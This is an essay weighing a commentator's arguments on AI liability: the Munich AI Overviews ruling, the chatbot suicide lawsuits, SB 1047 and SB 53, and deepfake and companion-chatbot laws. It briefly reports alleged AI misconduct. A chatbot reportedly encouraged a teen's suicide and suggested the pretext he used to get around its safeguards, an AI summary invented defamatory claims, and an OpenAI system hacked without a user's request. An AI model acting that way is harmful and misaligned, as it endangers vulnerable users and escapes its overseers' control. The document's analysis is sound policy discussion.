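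According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges denied Google host privilege because of the overview's wording, its invented claims and the publishers' lack of any other remedy. One version opened with "Yes" in response to a search about scams. The software also cited a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. The publishers could not sue the operators of the cited websites because those operators had not made the false claims. Volokh had raised the same concern about extending Section 230 to chatbots.

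Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges rejected this because a casual reader may believe a self-contained answer without checking it. A similar argument had helped OpenAI in *Walters*, although that case concerned one journalist who had doubted what he read. The remedies also differed, as the Munich court did not award damages but ordered Google not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it couldn't.

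The court treated the overview as Google's own statement when deciding who was liable. But when it weighed Google's interest in free expression, it gave the overview's opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. Google therefore bore a publisher's liability without the full benefit of a publisher's rights, whereas Miers's theory joins the two. American courts could do something similar, although the First Amendment gives publishers stronger protection than German law does.

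Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a convergence among German courts, including one in Hamburg that ruled on a chatbot's fabrication. The convergence is incomplete, because a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim before it after finding that the overview was not false. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

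### Causation in the suicide suits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Suicide Suit* (2025) describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against the company.

Miers argued against such claims in a March 2026 article with Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye and Michael Goodyear. Claims like battery fail, they argued, because the companies did not intend any harm. For negligence, a plaintiff must show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot, which they think may sometimes be possible. The plaintiff must also show proximate cause, a link between conduct and injury close enough for the law to hold the actor responsible. They expect most claims to fail on proximate cause, because suicide has many personal and social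 causes.

Setzer, for example, had shown signs of anxiety and depression. He was sleeping badly and had withdrawn from teachers and other students. Miers added in May 2026 that users in all the current suits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that Raine had reportedly sought help elsewhere first.

But a defendant can be liable without being the only cause of a harm, including for making an existing condition worse. Courts often decide proximate cause by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, and the families' best reply is that it was. The Raines call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI*). They allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never stepped in. Garcia accused Character Technologies of having "engineered" her son's dependency.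 In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids." If these allegations are true, the companies had evidence of the vulnerability that Miers and her co-authors offer as an alternative explanation.

Two of Miers's own statements help the families. She said in 2025 that most chatbot developers "do not have the right experts in the room" to respond to a crisis. In May 2026 she wrote that chatbot companies should always assume their users will talk about suicide. A plaintiff could cite the first as evidence of carelessness and the second as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. She has since pointed to improvements, including OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts, though that work came after Raine's death.

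The publisher theory might help OpenAI more than it hurts in a case like this. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the death was not foreseeable. A court that regarded OpenAI as a publisher could apply the same reasoning. But Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and knew nothing about the listener, whereas ChatGPT generated its replies for a boy who had told it he was suicidal.

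Miers thinks it would be unfair to blame a developer when a user deliberately evades its chatbot's protections, and she also notes that Raine reportedly got past several of ChatGPT's. But his parents allege that the chatbot itself suggested the pretext he used. If so, his case is a poor example of deliberate evasion.

### Whether liability would make chatbots worse

Miers also objects that lawsuits could leave people in distress with less help. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that a company facing liability for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself. Its chatbot may recommend a crisis line at the first sign of sadness, or end the conversation. Either response can deepen a person's shame, especially if they already know about crisis lines and wanted to talk to something else. Many people confide in chatbots because they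 fear a human would judge them or call the police.

Plaintiffs' demands give this fear some basis. Ruggeri (2025), in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, notes that families suing OpenAI have asked for a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations when self-harm or suicide comes up. They also want parental controls and age verification.

OpenAI's response to the Raine suit supports both sides. Within weeks, the company announced parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages. It also said it would try to alert parents, or in some cases the authorities, when a minor seemed to be in acute distress. Rozenshtein thought the suit was probably part of the reason, so the threat of liability may have produced safeguards the family wanted. Miers applauded the effort but warned that alerts could endanger children in abusive or intolerant homes, including those asking about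 their sexuality.

To show what young people might lose if chatbots were restricted, Miers and Yeh cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those users called the advice helpful. Miers rounds these figures to one in eight and over 90%. They match the survey, which RAND researchers and others published in November 2025, but the helpfulness figure comes from only about 140 users in a sample of 1,058. The researchers asked about advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and counted "somewhat" helpful as helpful.

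Users' reports that a chatbot helped them don't show that it is safe. A person can find a chatbot comforting while it reinforces a dangerous belief, and a survey cannot include anyone who has died. The same limits apply to a study of about 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Masnick, who supports Miers and Yeh in Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, acknowledges that the Replika data is several years old and self-reported. These studies are good evidence that many people value chatbots and would miss them, but they can't establish how often chatbots prevent or contribute to suicides.

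Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield like Section 230 to encourage better crisis support. Masnick compares the problem to *Prodigy*, in which a service became liable because it had tried to moderate. The comparison works for a company whose chatbot recognizes distress, responds with care and still fails to prevent a suicide, but less well if the chatbot encouraged it. Miers herself says it is reasonable to expect chatbots to avoid encouraging suicide. A shield that covered only failures to prevent suicide would therefore still let the Raines pursue their central claim.

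## Her case against state and federal AI laws

Miers thinks legislation can backfire the same way the suicide lawsuits can. She has argued against a California bill on the most powerful AI models, a federal law on sexual deepfakes and a California law on companion chatbots. In each case she expects companies to remove lawful speech or withdraw useful products out of fear.

### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted chemical attack. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, test each model before release, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down any copy they controlled.

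Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Gandhi (2024) wrote for Encode Justice, in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, that it was wrong to see the bill as a choice between innovation and regulation. Wiener told KQED that the danger was "not science fiction at all" and that people were already trying to cause the harms he had in mind.

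Miers attacked the bill in Techdirt's *SB 1047* on September 19, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. Chamber of Progress, her former employer, had opposed the bill since the spring, and its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cited her analysis.

Part of her article describes a version of the bill that legislators had already abandoned. She wrote that developers must decide before training whether they can make a "positive safety determination," and she criticized the bill's language on "hazardous capabilities." Both terms come from the spring draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarizes. That draft required developers to judge whether they could reasonably rule out that a model would help cause mass casualties or comparable harm.

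The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In June, an Assembly committee dropped the self-certification and the term "hazardous capability" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The final text instead barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or harm of comparable severity (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

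Miers was also wrong about which models the bill covered. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. She gave Google's BERT as an example, but BERT is a 2018 model much smaller than GPT-3. She put GPT-3 at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The Assembly committee's analysts estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

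She predicted that better chips would bring smaller companies over the threshold within five to ten years. But better chips also make training cheaper, and the bill would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, no matter how many operations it used. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure. Zvi, who supported the bill, stresses in *Guide to SB 1047* that the law would not apply "at all" to a company below the spending limits, apart from some protections for whistleblowers.

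Miers's argument about start-ups also conflicts with that of her former employer, Chamber of Progress. She feared for small companies that adapt large companies' models, whereas Chamber of Progress claimed that large companies were the ones that favored adapted models.

#### Other people's modifications

Companies often fine-tune an existing model on new data, and Miers claimed that SB 1047 would make them assess the model's safety after every update. The final bill put that kind of duty only on a company that trained a covered model itself or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Most start-ups would have fallen far below those thresholds.

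She was right, though, that the original developer would have some responsibility for what others did with its model, because the bill required it to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified version excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, but the developer's safety plan still had to address the risks of such changes. Miers warned that Google, Meta and OpenAI might respond by refusing to let anyone modify their models.

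The Assembly committee's analysts also had doubts. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (small chunks of text). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computing power that would have made them responsible for it. The legislature later softened the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care. That helped, but a company that released its model openly would still have had to guess what strangers might do with it.

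#### Reasonable care, audits and code

Miers called "reasonable care" vague and predicted endless legal battles. Courts apply the same standard in negligence cases, and the bill listed factors for them to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies. Only the attorney general could sue over an unsafe model. For a model whose training used computing power costing $100 million, the civil penalty could not exceed $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for a later one, though a court could also award damages.

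These limits make "endless" an exaggeration. But none of the listed factors was conclusive, so developers could rarely have known in advance that they had done enough, or judges have settled the question on a motion to dismiss.

She also thought that audits and reporting would discourage red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. If each discovery could be used against the company, she reasoned, developers might prefer not to know. She had some grounds for this, because the bill required developers to keep detailed test results and let the attorney general see the full audit report on request. But a court would also have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated its risks, so a company that avoided testing would have weakened its defense. She wrote of "every security flaw," but the 72-hour reporting rule applied only to incidents that demonstrably raised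 the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model.

Her constitutional argument relied on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a cryptographer challenged export controls on encryption software and courts treated his source code as speech. The case is weaker support than she suggested, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 opinion to rehear the appeal and never issued another. A court also might not treat an AI model as speech, because Bernstein wrote his code partly to share ideas with other scientists, while a model consists largely of numbers produced by training, which few people could read.

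### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, largely for reasons other than Miers's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A bill that met these objections could have applied to many of the small companies Miers wanted to protect. Newsom shared her concern about innovation but agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

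Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it covers models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report on each model before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

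SB 53 omits the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the duties before training, so most of what Miers criticized is gone. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weaker text to tech industry lobbying.

SB 53, the narrower law, did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system in 2026. Its author, Wiener, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 1047 might have required a report of the hack, because its list of safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the hack increased the risk of critical harm.

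New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California is also returning to stricter ideas. By September 2026 Newsom had signed new bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

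### Election deepfakes

California also passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and recipients of a deceptive deepfake sue anyone who knowingly distributed it with malice near an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such deepfakes after a complaint.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, challenged both laws. He had posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom had said that such a video should be illegal. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label, which at the required size would have filled Kohls's screen. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble brought related challenges.

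Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655 because the state wanted to hold platforms responsible for videos their users made. He also held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content when the state had less restrictive options, such as countering false videos with accurate information.

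The AB 2655 ruling protects a platform that hosts a deepfake, but it doesn't settle what happens when the platform's own tool generates one. If X's chatbot Grok wrote and voiced a fake campaign speech, X would have trouble arguing that the speech came entirely from someone else, as Meta did with its AI-written ads in *Bouck*. The AB 2839 ruling could still help X, because the First Amendment can protect a political video regardless of what software produced it.

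### The Take It Down Act

Section 230 offers less protection against Congress, which can override its own laws. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

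The Act grew out of cases in which students used "nudify" tools to make fake nudes of their classmates. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced it, said Snapchat had taken almost nine months to remove one girl's images. Victims need fast removal because other people can save and repost the images while they remain online. A lawsuit takes far longer, and Section 230 usually defeats it. Cecilia Barnes was still waiting about two months after Yahoo promised to help her, whereas the Act would have given Yahoo two days.

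Miers accepts that these images do serious harm, but she calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." A removal request needs only a signature, contact details, a description of the image and a statement of good faith. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no chance to reply. A platform is immune for removing too much in good faith but risks an investigation if it removes too little. Goldman, in comments on her article, lists what a platform would have to establish within 48 hours, including whether the requester is the person shown and whether that person consented. The platform can avoid this work by deleting the image at once.

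Copyright law has a similar removal system, with more safeguards. Requesters must declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act, and people can sue over false notices. Yet Goldman knows of no perjury prosecutions and calls the right to sue a "complete failure." So penalties for false requests alone would probably not solve the problem. Giving the person who posted the image a chance to reply might do more.

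The Act's wording is also somewhat tighter than Miers suggests. She wondered whether a request to remove "nudes of me from college" would be enough, but the requester must supply information reasonably sufficient to locate the image. She also feared that platforms would have to scan everything for duplicates, but the Act requires reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies."

She makes a better point about AI generators. She thinks the Act probably covers them but that it doesn't specify what they must do. X can delete an image that Grok has posted there, but Grok may be able to make another one a minute later. If a model was trained on someone's photographs, its developer cannot remove them from the model the way it would remove a post.

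#### *South Park*

Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." That July, *South Park* broadcast a fake public service announcement in which a deepfaked Trump wanders naked through a desert. Miers and Smith used the video as a test case for the Act. The television broadcast was probably exempt because the crime requires publication through an online service, but the show's creators had also posted the video on YouTube.

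The criminal case would be weak because few reasonable people would take the video for real footage. It ends with a political endorsement from Trump's penis, which has eyes. Miers and Smith thought a still image without this context might deceive someone. They also recognized that the Act excludes matters of public concern when the person shown is an adult, and expected the creators would "realistically" be fine. They worried more about an anonymous Reddit user without Paramount's lawyers.

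The removal rules pose a greater danger to satire. A platform that receives a request from the White House has two days to decide whether a video is an intimate deepfake or a joke about the president, and it faces no penalty for wrongly removing a joke. The removal duty took effect ten months after the *South Park* video first appeared, so the White House could not have used it then but could now. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how often they remove lawful material, so outsiders will have trouble checking Miers's prediction.

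### Cloned voices and companion chatbots

In 2024 Miers also testified on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets people sue over unauthorized imitations of their voices. The law also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is making them. That test is easier on developers than SB 1047 would have been, because a general-purpose audio program doesn't become unlawful whenever a customer clones a singer's voice. The maker of an app that advertises celebrity voices faces more legal risk.

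Miers argues that California's companion chatbot law could harm people who confide in a fictional character. She wrote in May 2026 that laws like California's "now require chatbots to break character." She gave the example of Nomi, whose chatbots stay in character even when a user mentions suicide. Its chief executive, Alex Cardinell, says some users have told their Nomi about childhood abuse they had never disclosed to anyone. Miers fears that abruptly switching to a standard warning would destroy this trust just when the user needs help.

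The law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to give notice that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human. The company must give users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours. It must also refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.

An adult who knows that Nomi is software can therefore talk to it in character for most purposes. The conflict is mainly over crisis referrals, and it may be smaller than Miers implies, since she reports that Nomi already refers users to crisis services when needed. An app could also show the referral beside the conversation while the character keeps talking. Miers's concern is still reasonable for teenagers, who must see the reminders whether or not they are confused.

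### How companies respond to liability

The best evidence for Miers's general prediction comes from the 2018 sex trafficking exception to Section 230. Within days of Congress's vote, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, even though most of the ads were lawful, saying it could not risk its other services. Miers cites the 2018 law as a precedent for the Take It Down Act. The comparison is fair because under both laws a platform can avoid a serious legal risk by deleting material that earns it little money.

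However, legislators want some services to withdraw. Miers notes that Mr. Deepfakes, a site for fake pornography, shut down before the Take It Down Act took effect, and that a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney led at least ten similar sites to close. She takes this to suggest that the Act may have been unnecessary. But the San Francisco closures show that the threat of liability can drive out harmful services, which weakens any argument that treats withdrawal as a harm in itself.

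There is less evidence that companies will abandon a profitable product. In May 2026 Miers acknowledged that new legislation had not stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, though she thought lawsuits might. She predicted that Nomi would have to remove features or leave the market, but more than four months after SB 243 took effect, she still described Nomi's approach in the present tense.

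Large companies can also try to change the rules. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies were seeking wording in state chatbot laws that would exempt some of their main products. If they succeed, the burden will fall more heavily on companies like Nomi. That would confirm Miers's warnings about small developers, even if the laws are modest.
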